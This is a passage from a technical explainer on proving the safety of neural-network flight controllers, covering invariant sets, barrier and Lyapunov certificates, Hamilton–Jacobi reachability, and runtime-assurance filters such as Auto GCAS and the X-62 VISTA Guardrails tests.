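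These paths can be artefacts of the method. An arrow from A to B and another from B to C don't imply that any single trajectory goes from A to C, since the states that arrive in B may not be the ones that leave for C. Under x⁺ = 0.9x, for example, every trajectory that starts in the cell from 1 to 2 leaves it within seven steps. But the cell maps to the interval from 0.9 to 1.8, which overlaps the cell, so the graph has an arrow from the cell to itself and therefore a path that stays there forever.

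Cutting this cell in half doesn't remove its loop, because the half from 1.5 to 2 maps to 1.35 to 1.8, which still overlaps that half. A cell loses its loop only when its upper end is less than about 1.11 times its lower end. The cells therefore have to shrink as they approach the target, and with four variables their number soon becomes unmanageable.

Mandal and colleagues replaced the grid with an induction proof and a certificate function trained together with the controller. The induction proof showed that the spacecraft eventually starts moving toward its target, and the certificate function proved that it stays safe and reaches the target.

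## Robust invariant sets and unlimited time

The two proofs that worked on the docking problem cover one step, or a few, from every state in a region, rather than following the spacecraft along its path. They then extend the result to later times. The simplest argument of this kind uses an invariant set, like the hexagon found earlier for the pitch model. If such a set contains every allowed starting state and no unsafe state, the aircraft stays safe for as long as the model describes it correctly.

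### Three kinds of invariance

The definitions differ in what they assume about disturbances and about the controller:

- An invariant set is one the closed loop never leaves when there is no disturbance.
- A robust invariant set is one the closed loop never leaves, whatever the allowed disturbance does.
- A controlled invariant set is one from which some choice of commands can always keep the system inside. It depends on the plant and the limits on its commands, before anyone has chosen a controller.

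A one-variable example separates them. Suppose an error x grows on its own, as it does in a statically unstable aircraft:

x′ = x + u + w, with |u| ≤ 2 and |w| ≤ 0.5

At x = 1.5, the strongest correction balances the error's growth and the worst gust, since 1.5 − 2 + 0.5 = 0. Beyond 1.5, the error grows under the worst gust whatever the command. The interval from −1.5 to 1.5 is therefore the largest controlled invariant set that allows for gusts.

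The controller u = −2x, limited to ±2, makes this interval robustly invariant. The weaker controller u = −1.2x commands −1.8 at x = 1.5, where the error shrinks at a rate of 0.3 in still air but grows at 0.2 in the worst gust. Under this controller the interval is invariant but not robustly invariant, and no other interval around zero is robustly invariant either. Showing that a particular network flies safely requires a robust invariant set, because a controlled invariant set shows only that safe flight is possible.

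### Checking only the boundary

A continuous trajectory can't leave a set without crossing its boundary. In 1942 Mitio Nagumo used this fact to derive a test for invariance. If the equations of motion have unique solutions, a closed set is invariant exactly when the motion at every boundary point is inward or along the boundary. For robust invariance, this must hold for every allowed disturbance. The earlier face-by-face test for boxes and hexagons is the same condition applied to sets with flat sides.

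Many proofs define the set as all states where V ≤ c, for some smooth function V of the state. If V has a nonzero slope along the boundary, the condition is that V′ ≤ 0 wherever V = c.

In discrete time, a proof of invariance has to cover the interior of the set as well as its boundary, because a single step can take the state from the interior to outside the set without landing on the boundary. For example, the rule x⁺ = 10x(1 − x²) maps both ends of the interval from −1 to 1 to zero, but it maps 0.5 to 3.75.

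### An ellipse for the pitch model

For the pitch model, α′ = −α + q and q′ = −4α − 2q + w, take

V = 4α² + q²

The states with V ≤ c form an ellipse that reaches √c/2 in angle error and √c in pitch rate. Along a trajectory,

V′ = 8α(−α + q) + 2q(−4α − 2q + w) = −8α² − 4q² + 2qw

The factor 4 in V makes the two αq terms cancel. These terms come from the opposite-sign cross-terms that ruled out order preservation and made the interval bound grow. Here the cross-terms move the state around the ellipse but not outward.

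To find how large the ellipse must be, rewrite the result as V′ = −2V − 2q² + 2qw. The last two terms together are at most w²/2, which they reach at q = w/2. If w̄ is the largest size of the disturbance, then

V′ ≤ −2V + w̄²/2

The ellipse is therefore robustly invariant whenever c ≥ w̄²/4. For gusts of up to 1 degree per second squared, the smallest such ellipse allows an angle error of 0.25 degrees, compared with 1.17 degrees for the hexagon. The actual worst case is about 0.2 degrees.

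Suppose a neural network replaces the controller and imitates it imperfectly. A verifier has shown that the network's elevator command is within 0.5 degrees of the original controller's whenever |α| ≤ 2.5 degrees and |q| ≤ 5 degrees per second. Each degree of elevator changes q′ by 10 degrees per second squared, and gusts change it by at most 3. Treating the network's error as part of the disturbance gives w̄ = 3 + 0.5 × 10 = 8, so c = 16. The ellipse reaches 2 degrees in α and 4 degrees per second in q, so it stays inside the box where the verifier's bound holds.

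A larger network error gives a larger ellipse:

| Network error (degrees of elevator) | w̄ | Smallest c | Largest angle error (degrees) | Largest pitch rate (degrees per second) | Inside the box? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8 | 16 | 2 | 4 | yes |
| 0.7 | 10 | 25 | 2.5 | 5 | just |
| 1 | 13 | 42.25 | 3.25 | 6.5 | no |

The proof in the first row assumes that the state stays in the box in order to show that it does. This isn't circular, for the same reason as in the earlier lift example.

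The argument fails in the last row because a state in the ellipse can have a pitch rate of 6 degrees per second, where nobody has bounded the network's error. The aircraft may still be safe there, but the proof doesn't show that it is. A better-shaped set would not help, because an error that varies freely within 1 degree, combined with the worst gusts, can push the pitch rate in the model to about 5.6 degrees per second, which is outside the box.

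Such certificates are local because the network's error bound holds only in a limited region, and extending the region usually loosens the bound. The linear model is also local, because its coefficients change with speed and altitude. Covering a whole flight envelope therefore requires many certificates and a proof that the aircraft can pass safely from one region to the next.

### Lyapunov functions and barrier functions

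Without disturbances, V in the pitch model is a Lyapunov function. It is zero at the target and positive everywhere else, and it decreases along every trajectory until the state reaches the target. Every ellipse V ≤ c is therefore invariant, and the state converges to the target. If a disturbance never stops, the state can at best be guaranteed to converge to a small set. For w̄ = 8, the bound V′ ≤ −2V + 32 means any excess of V above 16 at least halves every 0.35 seconds.

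A barrier certificate, introduced earlier for monotone systems, only has to separate the allowed starts from the unsafe states. Li and colleagues use a version that is positive inside the safe set and zero on its boundary. With the function written as h and κ as a positive constant, the condition is

h′ ≥ −κh

The function can decrease no faster than κ times its current value, so it never becomes negative. In the pitch example, h = 25 − V satisfies this condition with κ = 2 as long as the network's error stays within 0.5 degrees. The aircraft can move freely inside the ellipse, provided it slows its approach to the edge.

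If the condition only has to hold for some available command, h is a control barrier function and the safe set is controlled invariant. When the command enters the dynamics linearly, the left side is linear in the command at each fixed state. Its maximum is then at a corner of the command range, so checking the corners shows whether a safe command exists at that state. The verifier still has to cover the whole region of states, because this shortcut works only for commands. Control barrier functions are also the basis of filters that correct commands in flight.

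### Constraints that follow the network

Treating the network's error as a free disturbance discards information about when the error is large. A quadratic constraint keeps some of that information in a form that can be used to calculate V′.

Suppose the network is exact at α = 0 and its elevator error is at most 0.2 degrees for each degree of angle error. If y is the effect on q′, then |y| ≤ 2|α|, which is equivalent to

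4α² − y² ≥ 0

At the edge of the box this allows 0.5 degrees of elevator, the same maximum as before. Since the expression is never negative, adding it to V′ gives a valid upper bound:

V′ ≤ −8α² − 4q² + 2q(y + w) + 4α² − y²
= −4α² − 3q² − (q − y)² + 2qw

Dropping the square leaves V′ ≤ −V − 2q² + 2qw, which is at most −V + w²/2. Only the gust remains in w, so |w| ≤ 3 and the ellipse V ≤ c is invariant for every c ≥ 4.5. The smallest of these ellipses reaches 1.06 degrees and 2.1 degrees per second, about half as far in each direction as the ellipse from the constant error bound. Without gusts, V′ ≤ −V, so the angle error decays to zero, which does not follow from the constant bound.

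The same idea works inside the network. A ReLU unit with input h and output z satisfies z ≥ 0, z ≥ h and z(z − h) = 0. An optimisation program can multiply the constraints for many units by suitable coefficients, add them to V′, and search for V and the coefficients together. The method does not require monotonicity, but the problem grows with the number of units. Li and colleagues group such convex methods with others that typically scale poorly, partly because they make little use of graphics processors.

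### A flight controller that learned in the air

An early certificate for a neural flight controller, from 2010, also bounded the network's error and left its weights alone. Tiwari, in *Bounded Verification of Adaptive Flight Control Systems*, analysed a design of the type NASA used on its modified F-15. An ordinary controller tracks the desired roll, pitch and yaw rates, and a network that learns in flight tries to cancel the effect of damage. For each axis, the model is

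e′ = −K_p·e − K_i·s + d
s′ = e

where e is the tracking error, s is its accumulated sum over time, and d is the difference between the network's output and the actual effect of the damage. K_p and K_i are positive constants of the ordinary controller.

The certificate is a function of the form e² + b·s². With b = K_i, the terms in e·s cancel, just as the αq terms did in the pitch model, and the function's rate of change is −2K_p·e² + 2e·d. This is negative whenever |e| is larger than |d|/K_p. Tiwari proved that if d² never exceeds 1, then e² keeps returning to 1 or less, for any weights and any damage.

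The error may exceed that limit between returns, so this result is weaker than an invariant set. The proof also assumes that the network cancels the effect of the damage to within a fixed bound, which is the main thing a designer would want to know about a network that learns in flight. A separate analysis showed that the weights stay bounded if the damage and the network's basis functions are constant. Tiwari calls the assumption of constant basis functions a strong one. They are built from the aircraft's motion and commands, so they normally change in flight.

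### Training a controller with its certificate

V was easy to choose for the pitch model because the model is linear and has only two states. For harder systems, researchers train a second network to serve as V and then try to prove the required inequalities with a verifier.

Li and colleagues use the verifier α,β-CROWN, which accepts only boxes as input regions, whereas the set V ≤ c can have a curved boundary. They therefore rewrite each requirement as a condition that, for every state in a surrounding box, either V is outside the relevant range or it decreases fast enough. If the set touches the boundary of the box, they also check that the motion there doesn't lead out of the box. In continuous time, the verifier also bounds the slope of V by adding the slope calculation to the function it analyses.

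The proofs leave out a small region around the target, because V′ approaches zero there and even a slightly loose bound can't establish its sign. They show that trajectories enter that region and stay in it.

For disturbances in discrete time, their condition is

V(next state) ≤ (1 − κ)·V(state) + ψ(w)

with κ between 0 and 1. If ψ(w) never exceeds ν, every level of V from ν/κ upward gives a robust invariant set, provided the next state also stays in the box. With κ = 0.1 and ν = 0.5, for instance, a state at V = 5 leads to a value of at most 4.5 + 0.5 = 5.

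Engineers can train for such a proof by adding counterexamples found by the verifier to the training data and training again. Li and colleagues also describe certified training, which uses the verifier's bounds in the training objective. On a two-dimensional quadrotor model, a controller and certificate trained this way took a fifth of the time to verify. Verification time often limits how large a network engineers can use, though this result doesn't show that the controller flies better.

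Satellite docking shows how severe that limit can be. In *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates*, Mandal, Amir and colleagues (2024) first tried several network sizes without certificates. A controller with two layers of 64 units reached the docking region and stayed within the speed limit in all 4,000 simulated runs. But they chose two layers of 20 units for the controller and two of 30 for the certificate, because they wanted the smallest networks they could train and verify in a reasonable time.

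The certificate is a function V that is at most 1 at every allowed start and at least 1.00001 at every unsafe state. Whenever V is at most 1 and the spacecraft is outside the docking region, V falls by at least 0.0000001 per step. A trajectory that starts with V at or below 1 can therefore never reach an unsafe state. V can't keep falling by at least that amount forever in a bounded region, so the spacecraft must eventually dock.

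"Eventually" could mean a long time, because the required drop in V per step is so small that the certificate allows up to ten million steps for each unit V has to fall. In the earlier simulations, the controllers with at least 16 units per layer took 50 to 60 steps on average. Guaranteeing docking by a deadline would need a separate proof or a larger required drop per step.

Training the certificate in the standard way succeeded in only one of 25 attempts, for the smallest starting region, a square reaching 1 metre from the target in each direction. The team then fixed V in advance inside the docking and unsafe regions, so the network had less to learn. This extended the result to 3 metres, but training did not succeed for larger regions within the 12-hour limit.

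Combining certificates made it possible to cover more distant starting positions. The first controller brings the spacecraft to the docking region from nearby. The second only has to reach the region the first one covers, and each later controller extends the coverage outward in the same way. With five controllers and five certificates, the team covered starting positions up to 11 metres away in each direction in a little over nine hours. This is less than 1% of the area in the original benchmark, which allows starting positions up to 150 metres away. More stages can extend the coverage, but each one adds another controller and another certificate to verify.

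### k-induction

Ordinary induction proves that a property still holds after one step from any state. This proof can fail for a good controller if the spacecraft briefly moves away from the target before turning toward it. k-induction instead covers several steps. In the version Mandal and colleagues used for docking, the distance to the target, the speed or both must have fallen by a fixed amount after k steps. They measured distance and speed by adding the absolute values of the two components of each, which keeps the formulas piecewise linear.

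The spacecraft must at some point move closer to the target, because otherwise its speed would have to keep falling by the fixed amount until it became negative, which is impossible.

The team verified the property for positions up to 25 metres and velocities up to 0.2 metres per second in each direction, dividing this range into 71 regions. The number of steps needed ranged from 1 to 12, with a median of 3. The median region took 1.76 seconds to verify and the slowest about 72 minutes. Regions close to the target were the hardest to verify.

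The original controller had two layers of 256 units. It sometimes moved steadily away from the target before turning around, and the verifier found counterexamples for every number of steps tried. Mandal and colleagues made the proof possible by shrinking the network and changing the reward to favour direct approaches.

The result still doesn't prove that the spacecraft will dock, because it doesn't show that the spacecraft keeps approaching once it has started to. Mandal and colleagues leave that to future work. The argument also applies the property repeatedly, so it holds only if the spacecraft stays in the region where the verifier checked that property. An invariant set could guarantee this, as the ellipse did for the pitch model.

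### Computing the largest safe set

The methods described so far need a person or a training program to propose a set or a certificate. Hamilton–Jacobi reachability computes the largest controlled invariant set directly. It treats safety as a game in which the controller steers the aircraft away from unsafe states and an opposing disturbance pushes it toward them.

Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025), in *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, start from a function l(x) that is positive at safe states and zero or negative at unsafe ones. The distance to the nearest unsafe state is a common choice. The value S(x, t) is the smallest l along the trajectory from time t to the deadline T, when the controller and the disturbance both play as well as they can. If S is positive, the controller can keep the aircraft safe until the deadline.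 The value satisfies

min{∂S/∂t + H, l − S} = 0, with S(x, T) = l(x)
H = max over u, min over w, of ∇S · f(x, u, w)

A computer calculates the value S on a grid of states, working backward in time from the deadline, where S equals the safety margin l. The term H measures how fast the value changes under the best command and the worst disturbance. The term l − S keeps the value from exceeding the current safety margin.

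In the one-variable example from the start of this section, suppose that |x| ≥ 3 is unsafe. The controller can keep the system safe for 1 second from any start with |x| below 2.05. For 2 seconds the limit is 1.70, and for 5 seconds it is 1.51. As the time increases, the safe set shrinks to |x| ≤ 1.5, the largest controlled invariant set. When the computed set stops changing, a calculation over a fixed time gives a result for unlimited time.

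The method needs neither monotonicity nor convexity. The grid stores a value for every state, so the safe set can have holes or separate pieces, and the maximum in H is taken over intermediate commands as well as extreme ones. The method could therefore handle the earlier ridge and collision examples. However, values between grid points are approximate, so a strict proof also needs a bound on the numerical error.

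Computing time and memory grow exponentially with the number of state variables. Lin and colleagues solved a three-variable problem with 101 grid points per variable in at most 2 seconds on a graphics processor. With six variables, the same spacing would take about three weeks at that speed, and storing one value per grid point would take about 4 terabytes. Solving a 12-variable aircraft model therefore requires splitting it into smaller parts or approximating the value function. In *Reachability-Based Design Optimization for Aircraft Maneuverability*, Nguyen, Orndorff and colleagues (2026) restrict their design calculations to linear models for this reason.

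Three variables are still enough for some questions about flight envelopes. *Characterization and Analysis of Emergency Landing Flight Envelopes with Graded Safety Specifications* (Mballo, Ferguson and colleagues, 2026) computes the states from which an aircraft whose engines have failed can still land. The model tracks airspeed, flight path angle and height up to 36 metres, and the controller chooses only the angle of attack. Despite disturbances, the aircraft must touch down descending at no more than 0.91 metres per second.

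Airspeeds of 66 to 79 metres per second count as normal. Speeds down to 61 or up to 84 are allowed but use up a limited budget, and anything beyond is forbidden. In all the settings shown, every state at a height of 30 metres from which the aircraft could land was outside the normal speed range. An analysis that allowed only normal speeds would have ruled out a safe landing from that height.

Raising the penalty for abnormal speeds never enlarges the envelope. Mballo and colleagues use this monotonicity to find the right penalty with a one-variable search. When they let the envelope include at most 35% of the abnormal region, it reached a height of 33.5 metres.

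This envelope shows where a safe landing is possible, but a learned controller could still choose the wrong angle of attack inside it. Other researchers have used the same approach for structural damage, partial loss of thrust and actuator faults. Mballo and colleagues note that engineers establish flight envelopes mainly through flight tests.

### Checking a controller that misjudges its state

Hamilton–Jacobi analysis can also test a fixed controller. Lin and colleagues replace the best possible command with the one the controller gives, and let the adversary choose the error in the controller's estimate of the state. The command then depends on the erroneous estimate rather than the true state.

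One study analysed an aircraft taxiing at 5 metres per second. A network estimates the aircraft's position and heading from camera images, and a simple formula converts the estimates into a turn rate. The aircraft must stay within 10 metres of the centreline for 20 seconds. The analysis showed that it does so if the network's errors stay within bounds that cover 99.68% of the errors on a set of simulated test images. When the bounds were widened to cover 99.7%, the original controller failed the analysis, but one with different settings passed.

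The proof doesn't cover the remaining errors, roughly one in 300. A single larger error won't necessarily send the aircraft off the runway, but a camera in real weather may produce errors that never appeared in the simulator. The guarantee also ends after 20 seconds, so this part of the work doesn't establish invariance.

When the controller itself is a network, Lin and colleagues use α,β-CROWN to bound its possible commands at every grid state. They tested this Hamilton–Jacobi method on a three-variable rover model and compared it with NNV, a tool that propagates sets. NNV's unsafe regions were 1.9 times as large as the Hamilton–Jacobi method's for a horizon of half a second and 3.2 times as large for 2.5 seconds, because NNV's approximation errors accumulated. NNV took about 15 minutes on 24 processor cores, while the Hamilton–Jacobi method took less than half a minute on a graphics processor.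 The advantage depends on having few variables, since the grid has to cover the whole state space.

Lin and colleagues also tested a conventional rover controller with 10,000 random error histories from every grid state. These tests missed many of the unsafe states that the analysis found, because random errors tend to cancel out, whereas the worst case requires errors that keep pushing in the same direction.

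### Reusing a known safe envelope

For some problems, engineers have already proved which commands are safe. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, by Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, uses such results to avoid analysing the network and the aircraft together. Their method, VerSAILLE, starts from a control envelope, a rule that lists the allowed commands in each state. A proof in differential dynamic logic, which describes systems that combine software and continuous motion, establishes that any controller obeying the rule stays safe for unlimited time.

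Teuber and colleagues explain the method with a car following another that drives at constant speed. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the gap is 12 metres, the rear car is closing at 10 metres per second, and it can brake at 5 metres per second squared. It needs 10² / (2 × 5) = 10 metres of the gap to match the front car's speed. The states in which the gap is at least the distance needed at the current closing speed form a controlled invariant set, because full braking always keeps the car inside it.

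The controller updates every 0.1 seconds. If it accelerates at 4 metres per second squared until the next update, the gap will be 10.98 metres and the stopping distance 10.82, so the envelope allows it. At 5 metres per second squared, the gap would be 10.975 metres and the stopping distance 11.025, so the envelope forbids it. The rule covers the motion between updates, unlike the invariance tests for embedding systems.

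VerSAILLE then checks only whether the network chooses a command the envelope allows in every state of the invariant set. If it does, the controlled invariant set is invariant under this particular network, and the proof holds for the closed loop for unlimited time. The method doesn't compute a sequence of sets, so approximation error can't build up from step to step.

The stopping distance depends on the square of the speed, but most network verifiers accept only linear conditions. A second tool, Mosaic, divides the problem into linear approximations, then checks apparent counterexamples without approximation. It handles ReLU networks and, given enough time, either proves the condition or finds a real violation.

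Teuber and colleagues applied the two tools to networks that advise aircraft to climb or descend to avoid a collision. They proved safety for unlimited time in some scenarios, whereas the proofs in the competition's collision-avoidance benchmark described earlier covered only ten seconds. In other scenarios, they found the regions where the networks choose an unsafe advisory. Designers could use these regions to retrain the networks or to decide when a fallback controller should take over.

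A network that breaks the envelope's rule may still be safe, because the envelope can be more cautious than necessary. The larger obstacle for flight control is finding an envelope. Published envelopes exist for collision avoidance, but a learned inner-loop controller near stall would need a new one, based on a model of the aircraft's rotation, its actuators and the changing airflow. That model probably has too many variables for a Hamilton–Jacobi grid, so engineers would have to derive the envelope by hand or train a certificate and verify it.

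## Runtime assurance with a verified monitor and backup

Engineers can also leave the network unverified and supervise it in flight, an approach called runtime assurance. A monitor checks each command before it reaches the control surfaces. If the command would lead to an unsafe state, a simpler backup controller takes over or a filter changes the command.

The best-known system of this kind, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), supervises human pilots and has been carried by F-16s since 2014. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes how it works. Auto GCAS predicts the path of a recovery manoeuvre, which rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g, and flies the manoeuvre when that path comes too close to the terrain. In May 2016 a student pilot passed out in a turn of nearly 9 g, and the jet fell from above 17,000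 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Auto GCAS recovered it less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

The safety argument doesn't depend on who or what was flying before the recovery, so a neural network could replace the student, and engineers could retrain it every week without redoing the argument.

### When the monitor has to act

An aircraft can be within all its limits but bound to exceed one, whatever the controller does. The monitor therefore has to check whether the backup could still keep the aircraft within its limits.

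That requires a backup set, a set of states within the limits that the backup controller keeps invariant. A multirotor can hover. A fixed-wing aircraft can't stop, so its backup set might consist of level circles in clear air. Such sets are usually small, but the aircraft may leave the set as long as it can get back. At each update, the computer does the following:

1. Predict the state that the network's command would produce by the next update.
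2. From that state, simulate the backup controller for a fixed time.
3. Check that the simulated path stays within the limits and ends in the backup set.
4. If it does, pass the network's command. If not, use the backup's command.

The proof is by induction. Suppose the aircraft starts in a state from which the backup works. The computer accepts a command only if the backup will also work from the next state. When a command fails this check, the aircraft is still in a state that passed the previous check, so the backup can take over.

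A monitor must act earlier to allow for delay. Suppose an aircraft is sinking at 20 metres per second toward a minimum height, and the backup can accelerate it upward at 5 metres per second squared. Stopping the descent takes 20² / (2 × 5) = 40 metres. If sensing, computing and moving the control surfaces take 0.4 seconds, and the network's last command accelerates the aircraft downward at the same rate during that time, the aircraft loses 8.4 metres and is then sinking at 22 metres per second. Recovery takes another 48.4 metres, so the monitor has to act 56.8 metres above the minimum height. If it waited until 40 metres, the aircraft would fall almost 17 metres below the minimum. If the measured sink rate can also be wrong by 1 metre per second and the height by 3 metres, the monitor has to act at about 65 metres.

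The computer has to bound every path the aircraft could take in gusts, not just simulate one. This is a reachability problem that it must solve within a few milliseconds. The prediction also has to cover the time between sample points, since Hobbs and colleagues note that checking only those points doesn't strictly prove invariance.

The backup controller doesn't have to be verified if the computer stores its paths. When the backup fails to find a new safe path, the aircraft can fly the last path that passed the check, which ends in the backup set. Even a neural network could propose the paths. But the aircraft has to follow the stored path closely, so this works better for a drone in still air than for an aircraft in turbulence.

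### Correcting the command instead of replacing it

Switching between the network and the backup can be abrupt. It can also repeat rapidly if control returns to the network as soon as the danger has passed, because the network may steer the aircraft straight back to the limit. Auto GCAS avoids this rapid switching by holding its manoeuvre until the aircraft is clear of the terrain.

A control barrier function allows a gentler correction. Write the plant as x′ = f(x) + g(x)u. To enforce the earlier barrier condition, h′ ≥ −κh, the computer solves at every update

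minimise ‖u − u_net‖² over all u in U
subject to ∇h(x) · (f(x) + g(x)u) ≥ −κh(x)

where u_net is the network's command and U is the set of commands the actuators can carry out. The result is the permitted command closest to the one the network gave. For a fixed state, the constraint is linear in u, which makes this a quadratic program, a standard problem that computers solve very quickly. If disturbances also enter linearly and their limits form a box, checking the corners of the box covers them all.

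Take the unstable example from the discussion of invariant sets, x′ = x + u + w, with |u| ≤ 2 and |w| ≤ 0.5. Its largest safe interval runs from −1.5 to 1.5. For the upper limit, use h = 1.5 − x. In the worst gust, the constraint becomes

u ≤ κ(1.5 − x) − x − 0.5

and it gives these limits on the command:

| Error x | Largest command allowed, κ = 1 | Largest command allowed, κ = 4 |
|---|---|---|
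| 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 2 |
| 1 | −1 | 0.5 |
| 1.25 | −1.5 | −0.75 |
| 1.5 | −2 | −2 |

If the network commands 0 at x = 1, the filter with κ = 1 changes the command to −1, while the filter with κ = 4 lets it pass. A switch would also let it pass and then apply the full −2 close to the edge. A smaller κ makes the filter intervene earlier and more gently. Both filters are safe in the model if the computer updates the command continuously. A computer that holds each command between updates needs an extra margin, especially with a large κ.

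The program always has a solution here because −2 is available at the edge. If the set weren't controlled invariant, some states would have no command that satisfies the constraint. The filter therefore still requires finding a controlled invariant set, which was the hardest part of the earlier methods.

### Why a smaller command can be less safe

Clipping every command toward zero would make the aircraft in the example less safe, although it would be a much simpler safeguard. At x = 1, a command of −1.2 reduces the error in still air, but half that command lets it grow. Limiting all commands to ±1 also shrinks the range of errors the aircraft can recover from in the worst gust, from ±1.5 to ±0.5.

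Clipping works when a larger command always moves the aircraft closer to the limit. This holds for an unstalled wing over a limited range, but not for a stalled one. The filter therefore has to test the state that the command leads to rather than the size of the command.

The prediction also has to extend far enough ahead. In the earlier example of a tail-controlled aircraft, a nose-up command leaves the aircraft lower for the first 0.75 seconds. Near the ground, a filter that predicted only half a second ahead would rank pulling up as the most dangerous choice. Predicting until the aircraft reaches the backup set avoids this mistake.

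Separate safe ranges cause a different problem. In the collision example, only climbs and descents of at least 5 metres per second were safe. The filter picks the nearest safe command, so it changes a climb of 0.1 metres per second to a climb of 5, and a descent of 0.1 to a descent of 5. A change of 0.2 metres per second in the network's output can therefore change the corrected command by 10. If the output flickers around zero, the filter alternates between climbing and descending, and the aircraft stays roughly level and collides with the other one.

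The quadratic program can't produce this jump at a single state, because one linear constraint always leaves one unbroken range of commands. The choice is instead built into h, so the designer needs one barrier function for passing above, another for passing below, and a rule for selecting one and keeping to it.

### The VISTA F-16 flights

The X-62 VISTA, the modified F-16 that AI agents flew in the intercepts described earlier, has also flown with a filter based on control barrier functions. As far as the filter's developers know, it was the first full-size fixed-wing aircraft to do so. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) reports five flights with 14 test points between 9 and 20 September 2024. The tests involved no neural network; a human pilot flew the aircraft and deliberately tried to break the limits.

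The filter, called Guardrails, blends two commands:

u = (1 − λ)·u_pilot + λ·u_backup, with λ = e^(−βh)

The backup is a level 180-degree turn in whichever direction is shorter. The computer simulates this turn from the current state, and h is the smallest safety margin along the way. When the aircraft is far from every limit, λ is almost zero and the pilot has control. λ rises to 1 at the edge of the safe set, where h is zero and the backup has full control. The constant β sets how quickly control shifts between them.

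Averaging two commands works here, though it was a mistake in the collision example, because the proof doesn't require the blended command to be safe on its own. If the aircraft drifts toward the edge under the blend, λ rises until only the backup is left, and the backup can't cross the edge. Singletary and colleagues chose blending over the quadratic program because the program requires the slope of h, and computing that slope along a simulated manoeuvre takes more and more computation as state variables are added.

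Their model has eight state variables: three attitude angles, two horizontal coordinates, altitude, roll rate and load factor (lift divided by weight, which the pilot feels as g). It treats the aircraft as a point mass, ignores wind, and sets the angle of attack and the sideslip to zero. Roll rate and load factor follow their commands with a simple lag.

The tests limited load factor, altitude and position, separately and in combination. Load factor had to stay between 0.2 and 4 g. In the test that combined the load factor and altitude limits, altitude had to stay between 18,700 and 22,700 feet. A geofence closed off part of the airspace.

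The aircraft never violated the altitude limits or the geofence. In one test the pilot flew straight at the geofence, and the filter turned the jet parallel to it. The pilot then tried for about 25 seconds to roll toward the geofence, and the filter cancelled most of each command. In another test, the filter banked the jet to 75 degrees. A level turn at that angle requires 1/cos 75°, or about 3.9 g, which is nearly the maximum allowed.

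Load factor was the exception. For this limit, the filter only clipped the command. In the model, the load factor approaches its command without passing it, so limiting the command also limits the load factor. The real actuators are more complicated, and the measured load factor overshot the limit by fractions of a g. The pilot had asked for far more, so the filter clearly helped. Singletary and colleagues suggest adding a margin to the clipped command or using a better actuator model.

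When the pilot kept pushing against an altitude limit, λ fluctuated and the jet bobbed up and down. A steeper blending function would reduce this but give the pilot less control near the limit. The filter also intervened rather far from the altitude floor. In some tests the aircraft lost speed rapidly, and the team proposes adding limits on angle of attack and pitch. Because the model fixed the angle of attack at zero, the filter could not account for how close the wing was to stalling.

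### Filters that bound every disturbance

Guardrails simulates a single path. The embedding systems described earlier can instead bound all the paths that a limited disturbance could cause. A filter needs that bound only until the aircraft is back in its backup set, and two teams have shown that a small computer can calculate it fast enough.

In *Safety from Fast, In-the-Loop Reachability with Application to UAVs*, Llanes, Abate and Coogan flew two 700-gram quadrotors whose ordinary controller steered them into each other. The pair has eight state variables: two velocities and a roll angle for each drone, plus their horizontal and vertical separation. The backup controller makes the drones behave as if a damped spring held them 1 metre apart both horizontally and vertically.

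Position is awkward to use in a barrier function here. A level quadrotor's thrust points straight up, so changing the thrust doesn't move it sideways until it has tilted. At hover, the constraint in the quadratic program therefore no longer restricts the command. Llanes and colleagues instead apply the constraint to the drone's predicted state after up to one second under the backup, because tilting now affects where the drone will be by then.

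The filter ran 100 times a second, and each cycle usually took 2.5 to 3 milliseconds. The drones stayed apart. If the quadratic program had no solution, the computer would have used the backup's command.

The guarantee holds only for very small disturbances. It assumes that they change vertical acceleration by at most 0.0001 metres per second squared, which could move a drone by a twentieth of a millimetre in one second. The horizontal limit is even smaller, and any draught exceeds both. The drones also flew in a single vertical plane while a motion-capture system measured their positions. Adding state variables greatly increases the computation, because the filter evaluates the barrier function at every corner of the predicted box. The number of corners doubles with each added variable, from 256 with eight variables to 65,536 with 16.

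The spacecraft version makes a more realistic assumption about disturbances. In *Run Time Assurance for Spacecraft Attitude Control Under Nondeterministic Assumptions*, Abate, Mote and colleagues (2022) used a platform that floats on compressed air and turns almost without friction. A person with a joystick tried to point its laser into a ring about 18 feet away, and the filter had to keep the beam out. The model has five state variables, two for pointing direction and three for rotation rates. It allows disturbance torques of up to 0.02 newton metres about each axis, which is 4% of the thrusters' maximum torque about the two weaker axes.

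This filter switches between the joystick command and the backup. Ten times a second, it computes 156 boxes that bound the motion for 0.6 seconds under the joystick command and then for 15 seconds under the backup. It accepts the command only if every box avoids the ring and the last one lies inside the backup set. Computing the boxes takes about a millisecond. The laser never entered the ring.

Fifteen seconds is long for this kind of bound. Abate and colleagues kept the bound tight enough by describing the rotation with angular momentum instead of rotation rates. The same calculation without that change of variables gave much looser bounds. An optimisation done in advance produced the backup set and proved it invariant under every allowed disturbance.

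A person or a conventional controller gave the unsafe commands in all these experiments. The canyon drone described earlier is closer to the case of interest because a network gave the commands, and its check rejected most of them under a fixed worst-case disturbance. A loose bound in an offline proof produces an "unknown" and uses some computing time, but in flight it makes the monitor take control away from a network whose commands may have been safe.

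### A standard for bounding behaviour

In 2017 the standards organisation ASTM published a written practice for this architecture, F3269, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior of Unmanned Aircraft*. It applies only to unmanned aircraft and offers guidance on giving an authority evidence that runtime assurance keeps a "complex function" within acceptable limits. Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) takes "complex function" to include learned components. On this view, a learned component may still behave unexpectedly, as long as the architecture prevents that behaviour from affecting safety.

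The current version, ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), drops the restriction to unmanned aircraft. It presents runtime assurance as an alternative to design-time assurance for an unassured function. Hobbs and colleagues add that the revision made it possible to use filters as well as switches. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, a group that includes engineers from the FAA, Boeing and the German Aerospace Center, explain the revision in a paper.

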